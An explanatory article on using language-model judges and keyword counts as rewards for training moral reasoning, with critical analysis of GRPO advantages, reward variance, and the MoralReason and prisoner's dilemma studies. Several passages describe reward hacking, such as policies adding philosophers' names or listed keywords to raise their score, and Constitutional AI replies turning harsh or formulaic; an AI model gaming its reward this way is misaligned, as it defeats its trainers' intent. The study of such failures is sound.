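# Language-model judges as the reward for training moral reasoning: validity, reward variance and unvalidated judges

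## How a language model's score becomes a reward for moral reasoning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by letting it write answers, giving each answer a numerical reward, and adjusting the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics or programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final figure with the known solution or by running the code. Since at least 2022, researchers have also taken rewards from a second language model, called the judge, that rates the answers, and some now use such ratings to train models to reason about moral questions. The judge's score is a proxy for the ground-truth reward, which here is the quality of the moral reasoning, so training improves that reasoning only to the extent that the score tracks its quality.

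Moral questions need a judge because they have no answer key. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, they typically have several valid answers that reflect different ethical frameworks, whereas a mathematics problem usually has one. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) chose 680 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, because human annotators had disagreed about which action was better. They wanted the choice to be open before training so that a change in the model's decisions would show.

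A researcher could pick an ethical theory, label one action in each dilemma as correct under it, and reward the choice alone. But with two actions to choose from, a policy is right half the time by chance, and it can memorise the labels. An and Du want the model to learn a principle that also applies to dilemmas it hasn't seen in training, and they object that rewarding only the output leaves it unclear how the model reached its decision. The reward therefore has to depend on the reasoning, which is free text. People could grade it, but one pass over 1,000 dilemmas with eight answers each takes 8,000 grades, and the next pass needs new ones because the policy now writes different answers. For this reason, many researchers use another language model as the grader.

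### One training step

Suppose the prompt is a landlord's question about whether to evict a tenant who is three months behind on rent and has a sick child. The policy writes several answers, say four, and each is a rollout. (When the policy plays a game, a rollout is one played episode.) The answers differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. One may recommend eviction based on the contract, while another recommends a payment plan.

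The judge receives the prompt, an answer and instructions on what to look for, and returns a score. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage, which is how much better it scored than some baseline, and uses it to update the policy. The update makes an answer's words more probable after that prompt if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the change. Most set-ups also limit how much a single update can gain by shifting a word's probability, and penalise the policy for drifting far from the model it started as. The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times with new prompts.

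The policy update uses only the judge's score, not any reasons the judge writes out. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every token (a word or a piece of one) in an answer usually gets the same advantage. If an answer scores well for its argument and happens to open with a reference to Kant, training reinforces the reference along with the argument.

No person takes part in this loop, so training runs just as smoothly with an unvalidated judge, meaning one whose scores nobody has compared with human judgments of the same kind of answer.

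### How a judge arrives at a number

The simplest instruction is to give a score on a scale. For instance, Singh (2026), *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, had a judge rate moral reasoning from 0 to 4 on criteria such as whether the reasoning supports the action. Singh states that the judge is unvalidated against human moral judgments. A scale is easy to set up, but it leaves most of the decision to the judge, because the researcher only names the qualities to assess and the judge has to decide what counts as a 3. If the judge gives only whole numbers, ties will be common.

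A rubric lists weighted criteria, and the judge answers yes or no to each. Zhang and colleagues use rubrics from MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with human-written criteria. Criteria for things an answer should do have positive weights, and criteria for faults have negative ones. The reward is the share of the total positive weight for criteria the answer meets, minus the share of the total negative weight for faults it has, so it lies between −1 and 1.

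An invented rubric for the landlord case might reward an answer for considering the child's health (weight 3), considering the landlord's own finances (2) and proposing a concrete step (1), and penalise it for inventing facts (−2) or insulting the tenant (−2). An answer that considers the child's health, proposes a step and invents a fact earns 4 of the 6 positive points and incurs 2 of the 4 negative points, so its reward is 4/6 − 2/4, or about 0.17. Because the formula normalises positive and negative points separately, if a rubric has only one negative criterion, any answer that does what it penalises loses a full point, however small the criterion's weight, which is enough to cancel a perfect score on everything else. People write the criteria, but the judge decides whether an answer meets them, and it can be wrong.

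A reward can also be built by first comparing pairs of replies instead of giving each reply an absolute score. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model a conversation, two possible replies and one written principle, and asked which reply fitted the principle better. They used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options, for example 70 percent and 30 percent, as the label for the pair. They then trained a second model, the preference model, on many such labels to score single replies, and used that score as the reward. Either model can introduce errors into the reward.

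When the comparing model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent. Bai and colleagues clamped them to between 40 and 60 percent because the policy otherwise learned to give more extreme responses.

### From scores to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that came out of work on mathematical reasoning, compares the answers to one prompt with each other. Its baseline is their average score:

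advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean. If the judge gives the four answers to the landlord scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean is 3 and the differences from it are −1, 0, 0 and +1. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference, which here is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The table adds two other sets of scores.

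| Judge's scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 2.9, 3, 3, 3.1 | 3 | 0.071 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A gap of two points between the best and worst answer leads to the same advantages as a gap of a fifth of a point. If the smaller gap is judge noise and the answers are equally good, it still pushes the policy as strongly as a real difference would. Four equal scores would give zero divided by zero, so implementers put a floor under the divisor, as in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative update rule. The advantages are then zero and the policy gets no push. The exact advantages also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four, as statisticians often do for samples, changes an advantage of 1.41 to 1.22.

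The advantages depend only on the order of the answers and the relative size of the gaps between their scores. Adding a point to every score in the group, or doubling every score, does not change the advantages. A judge that is too generous therefore does no harm here as long as it is equally generous to every answer to the same prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts on which the scores vary little. For example, if answers are marked simply right or wrong and four out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 2.65. Some researchers have proposed leaving the division out, but the textbook points out that prompts on which nearly every answer fails and a few succeed would then count for less, and these may be the ones the model can learn most from. This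 argument for keeping the division is weaker when the scores come from a moral judge, because a single high score among eight may be an accident of scoring rather than a real success, as a correct sum would be.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a separate network, the value model, which learns during training to predict the reward. An answer that scores above the prediction has a positive advantage. PPO can therefore learn from one answer per prompt, but it requires training a second network that is often about as large as the policy. GRPO usually uses far more answers per prompt because it computes the advantage only from differences between their scores. The standard version of GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of an update, so the two differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. If all answers get the same score, GRPO learns nothing from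 them, and neither does PPO once its value model has learned to predict that score.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether a judge gives the same verdict when it scores the same content again. Validity is whether the verdict measures what it is meant to measure, here the quality of moral reasoning.

The landlord's case shows how a judge can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. One answer cites Kant on duty and Mill on happiness, recommends eviction, and never mentions the child. Another uses no philosophical terms, weighs the child's illness against the landlord's mortgage, and suggests a payment plan with a review date. People who disagree about whether to evict could still agree that the first answer misses something important. But a judge that rewards answers for naming philosophers could give the first answer 4 and the second 2 in all of a hundred trials.

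Consistent bias in a judge does more harm in training than random error. Random errors push the policy in different directions on different prompts, and much of their effect cancels out over thousands of updates. A judge that gives higher scores to answers that name philosophers pushes the policy in the same direction every time. The policy learns to include the names and its reward rises, though its reasoning need not improve, a failure known as reward hacking.

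Reliability still matters, since a judge's scores cannot track anything if they constantly contradict each other. It is also much easier to check than validity, because a researcher can run the judge twice on the same answers and compare the results. Checking validity requires human verdicts on the answers, and people will not all agree on moral questions.

### Two meanings of "reward variance"

Researchers without human verdicts sometimes look at how much the rewards vary. This is reasonable, since a policy can't learn from a judge that gives every answer the same score. But "reward variance" has two meanings in this literature. The stricter one is how much the reward differs among the answers a policy is likely to give to the same prompt. A theorem about how fast a policy can learn uses this quantity, and GRPO depends on it directly. The other is the standard deviation of the reward over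 training episodes, which Singh reports and also discusses as reward variance, though "episode spread" is a better name for it.

Rewards can vary across training episodes even when they don't vary among answers to the same prompt. Suppose the judge gives every answer about the landlord a 1 and every answer to a second dilemma, about a broken promise, a 3. If training alternates between the two, the rewards across episodes have a standard deviation of 1, which looks adequate. But the reward variance on each prompt is zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from the judge.

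The spread between episodes can also be close to zero when answers to the same prompt get different scores. If half the answers to each dilemma score 1 and the other half score 3, and the log records the average of a large batch for each episode, every entry will be close to 2.

If each episode records a single answer and the policy stays fixed, the variance over episodes equals the average reward variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' average scores. The total alone is not enough to tell how much comes from each part. A real policy also changes as it trains, so a steady rise in reward from 1 to 3 increases the variance over episodes by itself.

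### Written principles and rules of the game

Training a model on another model's judgments of its behavior owes much to Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic published in December 2022. Developers had typically relied on tens of thousands of human preference labels. Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they used 182,831 comparisons made by a model, each under one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle asks for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. On 438 pairs of replies with a known better answer, large models that reasoned step by step picked the better reply nearly as often as preference models trained on human labels. Crowdworkers also preferred the finished assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. These results are good evidence about harmlessness,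 which is narrower than the quality of moral reasoning. Too much training also led to reward hacking, in which some replies became overly harsh and others included the same stock reassurance whatever the question. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it uses its current constitution, a long statement of the values it wants its model Claude to have, at various stages of training. It added that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

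A moral reward can also do without a judge. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, wrote the values into explicit rules instead of leaving them implicit in preference data. Their policy played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, each without knowing the other's current choice. The points per round are these, with the policy's first:

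| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Policy cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Policy defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more point in that round than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating. Repeating the game complicates the temptation to defect, because each player can respond to the other's last move.

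Tennant and colleagues turned two ethical theories into rewards for this game. In deontological ethics, an act's rightness depends on whether it follows a norm, and the norm they chose was not to defect against someone who had just cooperated. The model lost 3 points for breaking it and got 0 for any other legal move. In utilitarian ethics, an act's rightness depends on the total welfare it produces, so the utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points, which was 6 when both cooperated, 4 when one did and 2 when neither did. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, with PPO for 1,000 episodes. In the main experiments, the model's opponent played tit-for-tat, repeating the other player's last move. With the game's own points as the reward, the model learned to defect. With the deontological reward, it learned to avoid defecting against a cooperator nearly 100 percent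 of the time, and with the utilitarian reward, it learned mutual cooperation.

Such a rule is perfectly reliable, and anyone can recompute the reward from the record of moves, but the policy may not learn the intended rule from it. The utilitarian policy kept cooperating in another game where the best joint result required defection. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it had acquired a bias towards cooperation because cooperation was always best for the pair in the training game. *Pedagogical Games*, later work with explicit moral rewards, reports up to 35 percent fewer harmful actions in environments unrelated to the training games. The reduction appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, where players decide what to contribute to a common pool, and not after two-player reciprocity games.

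The rules also apply only to the move. Tennant and colleagues instructed the model not to explain its reasoning and capped its answers at two tokens, just enough to name an action. A policy could receive the full reward for a move it chose for a reason that no moral theory would accept, or for no reason. Singh later added a judge to the same game to score the reasoning that this design leaves out.

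## Rewarding moral vocabulary without a judge: the MoralReason experiment

Unlike Tennant and colleagues, An and Du rewarded the reasoning as well as the choice in *MoralReason* (November 2025). They used a short program instead of a judge. It checked which action the policy chose and counted how many words from a fixed list appeared in its reasoning.

### Where the dilemmas and their labels came from

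The 680 dilemmas come from MoralChoice, a dataset that Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) used to survey the moral preferences of 28 language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand, ten for each of ten common rules such as "do not kill" and "do not break your promises". They then had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 2,000 more from these examples, and removed duplicates and incoherent stories. They instructed the model to make breaking the rule attractive, and to write keeping the rule as action 1 and breaking it as action 2.

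MoralChoice has no human verdicts on what to do in its 680 ambiguous dilemmas, although An and Du describe them as dilemmas on which human annotators disagreed about the better action. Scherrer and colleagues asked annotators which action was better only for a separate set of clear-cut scenarios. For the ambiguous ones, the annotators marked which rules each action broke, and the researchers decided whether each scenario was ambiguous enough to keep.

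An and Du had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reason through every dilemma and choose an action three times, once as a utilitarian, once as a deontologist and once under virtue ethics, under which a choice is judged by what it shows about a person's character. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. Claude chose to kill him as a utilitarian but refused under the other two frameworks. The resulting dataset, Moral-Reason-QA, has 2,040 entries, each with a chain of reasoning and a choice.

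An and Du report no check of these labels against human ones. A check might be useful, because Scherrer and colleagues found that several large models, including an early Claude, had clear preferences on many of the ambiguous dilemmas and mostly agreed with one another. Claude Sonnet 4 is a much later model, but if it has such preferences, they could affect its account of what a utilitarian would do.

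In about three quarters of the dilemmas, all three frameworks led Claude to the same action. An and Du discarded these and kept the 171 on which the frameworks disagreed, using the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. They first fine-tuned it on sample answers so that it would write its reasoning in a set format, then used GRPO for up to 150 steps with four answers per prompt. Each framework had its own training run.

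### The reward

An answer gets 3 points for choosing the action that the target framework favours, −1 for choosing the other action and −3 if the program can't identify the chosen action. It also gets 0.3 points for each of the framework's keywords that appears in the reasoning, up to 2 points for keywords. Each keyword counts only once, so an answer needs seven different keywords to reach the cap.

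| Choice | Points for the choice | Total with no keywords | Total with seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured action | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Other action | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unclear | −3 | −3 | −1 |

The count is perfectly reliable, but its validity is doubtful. If "duty" is on the deontological list, a landlord who writes "I have no duty to this tenant" earns the same 0.3 points as one who works out what the duty requires.

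An and Du added the keywords partly because a reward for the choice alone is sparse, meaning that it often gives the policy nothing to learn from. They argue that the cap prevents superficial alignment, in which the reasoning has the right words but the decision is wrong. They also write on their project page that the keyword reward can't compensate for choosing the wrong action. This is true of the totals, since the worst answer with the favoured action gets 3 points and the best answer with the other action gets 1.

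### What happens when all four answers agree

GRPO, however, trains on each answer's advantage within its group, not on total rewards. The following analysis applies GRPO to An and Du's published formula and isn't an experiment they ran.

Suppose all four answers choose the favoured action and contain two, three, three and four keywords. Their rewards are 3.6, 3.9, 3.9 and 4.2. Each includes the same 3 points for the action, which disappear when GRPO subtracts the group's mean of 3.9. The remaining differences of −0.3, 0, 0 and +0.3 come entirely from the keywords. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.21, gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Answers that a judge scored 2, 3, 3 and 4 would get the same advantages.

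The same thing happens if the policy chooses the wrong action in all four answers. With the same keyword counts, the rewards are −0.4, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, and the advantages don't change. GRPO then reinforces the wrong answer with the most keywords. The updates to the decision's probability largely cancel, because the decision is the same in every answer and the advantages add up to zero, so the policy mainly learns to use more of the listed words.

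The action has much more influence when the answers in a group choose different actions. If the answer with four keywords had chosen the other action, the rewards would be 3.6, 3.9, 3.9 and 0.2, and the advantages about 0.45, 0.64, 0.64 and −1.73. But even then, the cap doesn't guarantee that training will discourage every wrong answer. For example, one answer might choose the favoured action with no keywords, while three choose the other action, one with seven keywords and two with none. The rewards would be 3, 1, −1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5. The wrong answer with seven keywords would be above the mean, so its advantage would be about 0.30 and training would make it more likely.

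The four answers in a group agree more often as training succeeds. Leaving unclear answers aside, all four agree in one group out of eight if the policy chooses the favoured action half the time, in 41 percent of groups if it does so 80 percent of the time, and in 66 percent if it does so 90 percent of the time. As the policy gets better at choosing, more of its remaining training is about wording.

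All this depends on dividing by the group's standard deviation. An and Du based their implementation on TRL, an open-source training library that does this by default, according to its guide to the algorithm, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. They list their main settings and don't mention changing this one, so they probably used the default. Without the division, the advantages in the first example would be −0.3, 0, 0 and +0.3, and groups whose responses choose different actions would dominate training.

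*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), a paper on general reasoning, not morality, describes the same mechanism for a small extra reward added to a main reward for agreeing with the majority answer. When every answer in a group agrees, the size of the extra reward approximately cancels out of the advantages. Lowering the reward in An and Du's formula from 0.3 points per keyword to 0.03 would therefore reduce the keywords' influence in groups that disagree on the action, but make almost no difference in groups that agree.

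When every response in a group chooses the same action, a reward for the action alone gives the policy nothing to learn from. A good measure of reasoning could provide a useful signal in these groups, but a keyword count is a poor measure, and nothing else affects the update.

### What the trained models did

An and Du tested the models with a neutral prompt that named no ethical framework. They scored each model's alignment with each of the three frameworks, and the three scores sum to 1. For each training run, they reported the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that scored highest on the run's target framework.

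| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels, step 150 | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels, step 75 | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Trained on virtue labels, best score at the start | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian model improved through to the end of training. The deontological model peaked halfway and then declined, which An and Du attribute to possible overfitting or instability. Training on virtue labels lowered the virtue score. An and Du think this is because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, but its starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. The keyword reward may have contributed, because a policy that already favours one kind of action will more often give four answers that agree, but nobody has tested this explanation.

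Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test dilemmas makes the results look better than they would on new dilemmas. This matters most for the deontological model, whose score fell after its best checkpoint, and less for the utilitarian model, whose best checkpoint was its last.

The scores are also easy to misread. An and Du start with the share of dilemmas in which the model chose each framework's action, then apply a softmax, a formula that exaggerates the differences between the shares. The amount of exaggeration depends on a setting called the temperature, which they don't report. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, a model that chose the utilitarian action in 80 percent of dilemmas, the deontological action in 40 percent and the virtue action in 45 percent would get a utilitarian score of about 0.95. (The percentages can add up to more than 100 because two frameworks often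 favour the same action.) A score of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian action in 96 percent of dilemmas.

A model could also get a high utilitarian score without any utilitarian reasoning, by always choosing action 2. Because of how Scherrer and colleagues generated the dilemmas, action 1 is usually the one that keeps the rule. An and Du label it the deontological choice in 508 of the 680 dilemmas, the virtue choice in 486 and the utilitarian choice in 398. The frameworks' labels differ only in the 171 dilemmas that An and Du kept, so the whole imbalance falls there. In those 171, always choosing action 2 would match the utilitarian label about 110 more times than the deontological label and about 88 more times than the virtue label. The temperature can't be above about 0.24, because at higher temperatures no set of choices could produce scores as far apart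 as 0.964 and 0.014. At any temperature up to that limit, always choosing action 2 would give a utilitarian score of about 0.85 or more, if the 50 test dilemmas have the same mix of labels as the 171.

The published results don't rule out such a shortcut, though this calculation doesn't show that the model learned one. Scherrer and colleagues presented every dilemma with the actions in both orders because the order can affect a model's choice. An and Du's sample prompt lists action 1 as option A and action 2 as option B, and they don't mention shuffling them. Repeating their test with the options swapped would reveal a habit of picking B, but not a habit of breaking whatever rule the dilemma is about, which would be harder to distinguish from utilitarianism.

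Claude's deontological labels correlate more strongly with its virtue labels (0.73) than with its utilitarian ones (0.54). A model that had learned to make deontological choices should therefore score higher for virtue than for utilitarianism, but the model trained on deontology scored 0.079 for virtue and 0.265 for utilitarianism. The 50 test dilemmas may be unusual, or the model may have learned something that only partly overlaps with the labels.

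Both the training labels and the test labels came from Claude Sonnet 4. The gains are good evidence that training can move a small model's choices towards those that another model labels utilitarian or deontological, including on dilemmas that weren't in the training data. An and Du didn't ask people who hold those theories whether they would accept the choices.

The MoralReason experiment also didn't measure the policy's reasoning. Its alignment score counts only the chosen action, and the paper reports no training run without the keyword reward. The results therefore can't show whether that reward improved the policy's decisions, improved its arguments or only added the rewarded terms to its answers.

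An and Du acknowledge that keywords and decisions may not fully capture moral nuance. Their suggested improvements include measures that respond to meaning instead of particular words, and "learned evaluators", models that assess the reasoning. Singh, who cites their work as an inspiration, replaced the keyword count with a language-model judge.

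## A prisoner's dilemma study with an unvalidated judge

In a September 2026 study, Singh trained the same models twice, once with a moral rule in the reward and once with a judge's score in its place. Singh wanted to test whether either kind of training makes a model harder to corrupt, so the main tests measure how the models behave when instructed to play an immoral role. Singh had no human ratings to compare the judge with and used the spread of the rewards as indirect evidence that the scores carried a useful signal. A control run with random rewards in the same study undermines that evidence.

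### The judge's part in the reward

Singh kept the game, the tit-for-tat opponent and the PPO training of Tennant and colleagues. The policy now also wrote out its reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored that reasoning from 0 to 4 on four dimensions:

- framework alignment, meaning consistency with deontological ethics
- reasoning quality
- action coherence, meaning that the reasoning supports the chosen move
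- a "gamification penalty", which Singh doesn't explain but which is presumably for reasoning written to please the judge.

The judge ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes its answers as repeatable as possible. This helps its reliability but not its validity. The full reward was:

reward = game points + 0.5 × judge's score

In the comparison run, an action reward based on a deontological rule replaced the judge's score, with the same multiplier of 0.5. With Tennant and colleagues' game points, defecting earns one point more than cooperating in a round, so the judge would have to score a cooperative answer two points higher than a defecting one to cancel that advantage.

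Singh trained three open models: the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 (9B and 27B), and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In a "selfish" run of each model, the only reward was the game points.

### How the models behaved under hostile instructions

The main test uses short stories that end in a choice between four actions. In one, a poor family can't pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. Each action has a rating from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. A model's score for choosing an action is the average of the five ratings, so lower is better. Singh then tested the models on the same stories after five kinds of instruction to adopt an immoral role or outlook, and called the average rise in score the degradation. A model that ignores the instructions has a degradation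 near zero.

On 30 stories, the untrained 27B Gemma had a degradation of 0.162 and the selfish version 0.153. Both moral rewards reduced degradation to about 0.03. For the 9B Gemma, it fell from 0.180 to 0.046 with the action reward and to 0.061 with the judge's reward. For Llama, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Training on a two-player game changed choices in stories about medicine, which is surprising because training on two-player reciprocity games in *Pedagogical Games* didn't carry over to unrelated environments. Both results can be right, since Singh measured resistance to bad instructions more than everyday conduct.

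### Spread in place of human verdicts

Singh's indirect check assumes that a wider spread of scores means a more useful signal. If so, the wider the spread, the better models trained with the judge should do relative to models trained with the rule. The figures are for the episode spread.

| Model | Episode spread | Degradation, judge reward | Degradation, action reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
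| Gemma 2B | 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.037 | +0.020 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.04 | 0.061 | 0.046 | +0.015 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.032 | −0.001 |
| Llama 8B | 0.03 | 0.027 | 0.043 | −0.016 |

A positive gap means that the judge's reward protected the model less well than the action reward did. Within the Gemma family, the spread grows with model size while the gap shrinks to zero. Singh takes this as a sign that the judge's reward works better when its scores vary more, but says more training runs are needed to confirm it.

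Singh doesn't report a correlation between spread and gap. The figures in the table give a correlation of about −0.84 for the three Gemma models, but with three data points, chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, more than a third of the time. Adding Llama weakens the correlation to about −0.38.

The table doesn't support Singh's claim that Llama's result is consistent with the trend. Singh makes the claim because Llama's gap is negative, like the largest Gemma's. But Llama has a smaller spread than the 9B Gemma, so the trend predicts a gap between +0.015 and +0.020. The actual gap is −0.016, the most favourable to the judge of all four.

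The gaps are also much smaller than their uncertainty. Llama has the largest gap of the three models Singh trained, and each of the two figures it is calculated from has a 95 percent margin of error of more than 0.05. Comparing the models story by story would have narrowed the intervals, but we can't tell from the published figures whether any of these gaps differs from zero.

The trend also depends heavily on the 2B model, which Singh credits to Tennant and colleagues. Their published reward didn't use a judge, and their model gave two-token answers with no reasoning to score. Singh's appendix doesn't describe a 2B run, and Singh plans to release only the three larger models. The judge's scores for the 2B model, which average 0.56 with a spread of 0.01, must therefore come from another experiment that Singh doesn't identify.

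Without the 2B row, the correlation for the remaining three models is about +0.48, so a wider spread goes with a worse result for the judge's reward. This figure is no more trustworthy than −0.84, but the change of sign shows that the apparent trend depends on a single row of unknown origin.

### A reward with no information in it

The random-reward control is much better evidence. Singh trained four versions of the 27B Gemma again, three of them with a hostile role instruction in front of the prompt in a quarter of the episodes. Of these three, the first was trained on the action reward, the second on the judge's reward, and the third on a random number between 0 and 4. The fourth version had random rewards and no hostile instructions. Singh then tested all of them on 205 stories, with five random seeds.

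| Training of the 27B Gemma | Mean degradation | 95% interval | ETHICS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.168 to 0.182 | 78.0% |
| Random reward, hostile instructions | 0.168 | 0.158 to 0.177 | 78.1% |
| Random reward, no hostile instructions | 0.177 | 0.174 to 0.180 | 78.0% |
| Action reward, hostile instructions | 0.045 | 0.041 to 0.048 | 67.2% |
| Judge reward, hostile instructions | 0.030 | 0.027 to 0.033 | 67.9% |

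(ETHICS is a test of moral judgment with human labels, discussed below.)

Random rewards had no measurable effect, even though those runs lasted 127 episodes, compared with 95 for the runs with moral rewards. So neither seeing hostile instructions during training nor running PPO on this game explains the improvement alone. In a story-by-story comparison, the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the models trained on the judge's reward and on random rewards is 0.003.

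The improvement was uneven. The model trained with the judge almost completely resisted four of the five kinds of instruction, but instructions to play a named fictional character still raised its score from 0.045 to 0.167. (The untrained model went from 0.060 to 0.280.)

The table also suggests that the judge's reward works better than the action reward. The intervals don't overlap, but they measure variation between seeds on the same 205 stories, and a different set of stories could change the gap. The comparison is also unfair to the action reward, which is a rule about when not to defect. The 27B Gemma cooperated in more than 95 percent of rounds before training, so the rule had little to correct, whereas the judge scored every answer.

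### The size of the judge's spread

Singh describes the random reward as noise of "equal magnitude" to the judge's score. Both can range from 0 to 4, but the judge may use only a small part of that scale.

Random numbers spread evenly over a range of 4 have a standard deviation of about 1.15 (the range divided by the square root of 12). The judge's reported spread for the same model is 0.05, about 23 times smaller. But this comparison is valid only if both numbers describe single answers on the same scale, and they probably don't.

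Singh reports the spread "across training episodes". The training runs that stopped after 95 episodes contained 3,040 rollouts, so one episode is a batch of 32. If Singh first averaged the scores in each episode, the random rewards should be averaged the same way. Averaging 32 independent numbers divides their standard deviation by the square root of 32, which reduces 1.15 to about 0.20.

The scale is also uncertain. The judge's average score for the 27B Gemma's reasoning is 0.54, which would be very low on a scale from 0 to 4. If Singh divided the scores by four before reporting them, the average was 2.16 out of 4, and the spread was 0.20 points rather than 0.05.

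| Meaning of the reported 0.05 | Judge's spread in points | Random reward's spread in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, scale of 0 to 4 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 23 |
| Averages of 32 answers, scale of 0 to 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Single answers, scale of 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 6 |
| Averages of 32 answers, scale of 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

Singh doesn't say whether the judge gives only whole numbers, but if it does, the last row is the most plausible. Whole-number scores that average 0.54 have a standard deviation of at least 0.50, because some must be 0 and others 1 or more. Even averages of 32 such scores would normally have a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is more than the reported one. Whole-number scores that average 2.16 can produce the reported standard deviation, but only if it was calculated from averages of scores rather than individual scores.

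So the random reward may have varied about as much as the judge's score, or 23 times as much. Even if their episode averages varied equally, the two rewards might not have been equally variable in training, because PPO learns from single rollouts and part of the spread in the judge's episode averages may reflect a rise in scores during training.

This uncertainty does little to weaken Singh's main conclusion, because if strong random pushes left the model's behavior unchanged, weaker ones probably would have too. But Singh hasn't shown that the noise was of equal magnitude. A cleaner control would shuffle the judge's real scores among the answers, which would keep exactly the same spread of rewards but remove any connection to what the policy wrote.

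### High spread without learning, and learning without spread

A wide spread of scores doesn't show that a judge can recognise good moral reasoning, because random scores can vary just as widely. On each row of the table above, the random reward varies at least about as much as the judge's score, and it also differs between answers to the same prompt. By the reasoning behind Singh's check, it should have been a good training signal, but the policy learned nothing useful from it because the reward had no connection to the answers.

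The action reward poses the opposite problem for the check, because a large gain followed even though the reward seems to have varied little. In the run that reduced degradation to 0.045, it was positive in just 10 of 3,040 rollouts. If each of those rewards was worth one point, the average per episode would have a spread of about 0.01, a size Singh calls negligible for the judge's scores at 2B.

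The figure of ten may be too low because it includes only positive rewards. The rule that Tennant and colleagues published gives −3 or 0, and if Singh's version also included penalties, the figure omits them. The model cooperated 97.6 percent of the time, so there could have been about 70 defections if each rollout is a single move. Even if all of those were penalized, the action reward would have been zero in the great majority of rollouts.

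Singh proposes that rare rewards can still steer training if they push in a consistent direction, and calls this a "sub-threshold alignment signal". Singh also acknowledges that any sparse reward might have had this effect, whether or not its content was moral.

Another reason for caution is that, in the earlier runs without hostile instructions in training, the action reward and the judge's reward produced 27B models with almost identical results on ETHICS. Their accuracy never differed by more than one question in 200, whether the models were tested with no instructions or with any of the five kinds of hostile instruction. It would be odd for a reward that almost never fires and one that scores every answer to have such similar effects. Something else that the two runs shared may have contributed, but it can't be the game points alone, because the selfish run also had them and its accuracy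 hardly changed.

### Random rewards that raise mathematics scores

Random rewards can change a model, which affects what a random-reward control can establish. The best-known example comes from mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

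Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to clipping, which limits how much an update can gain by changing a word's probability. Random advantages average out to zero, so they would have no systematic effect without clipping. The limit applies to the ratio of the new probability to the old. With a 20 percent limit, a word with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it because no probability exceeds 1. Updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do, which in this case was to work through problems by writing Python code without running it. The model was more often right when it did this, and the share of answers with code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the consistent gains disappeared, and individual runs improved or worsened by chance.

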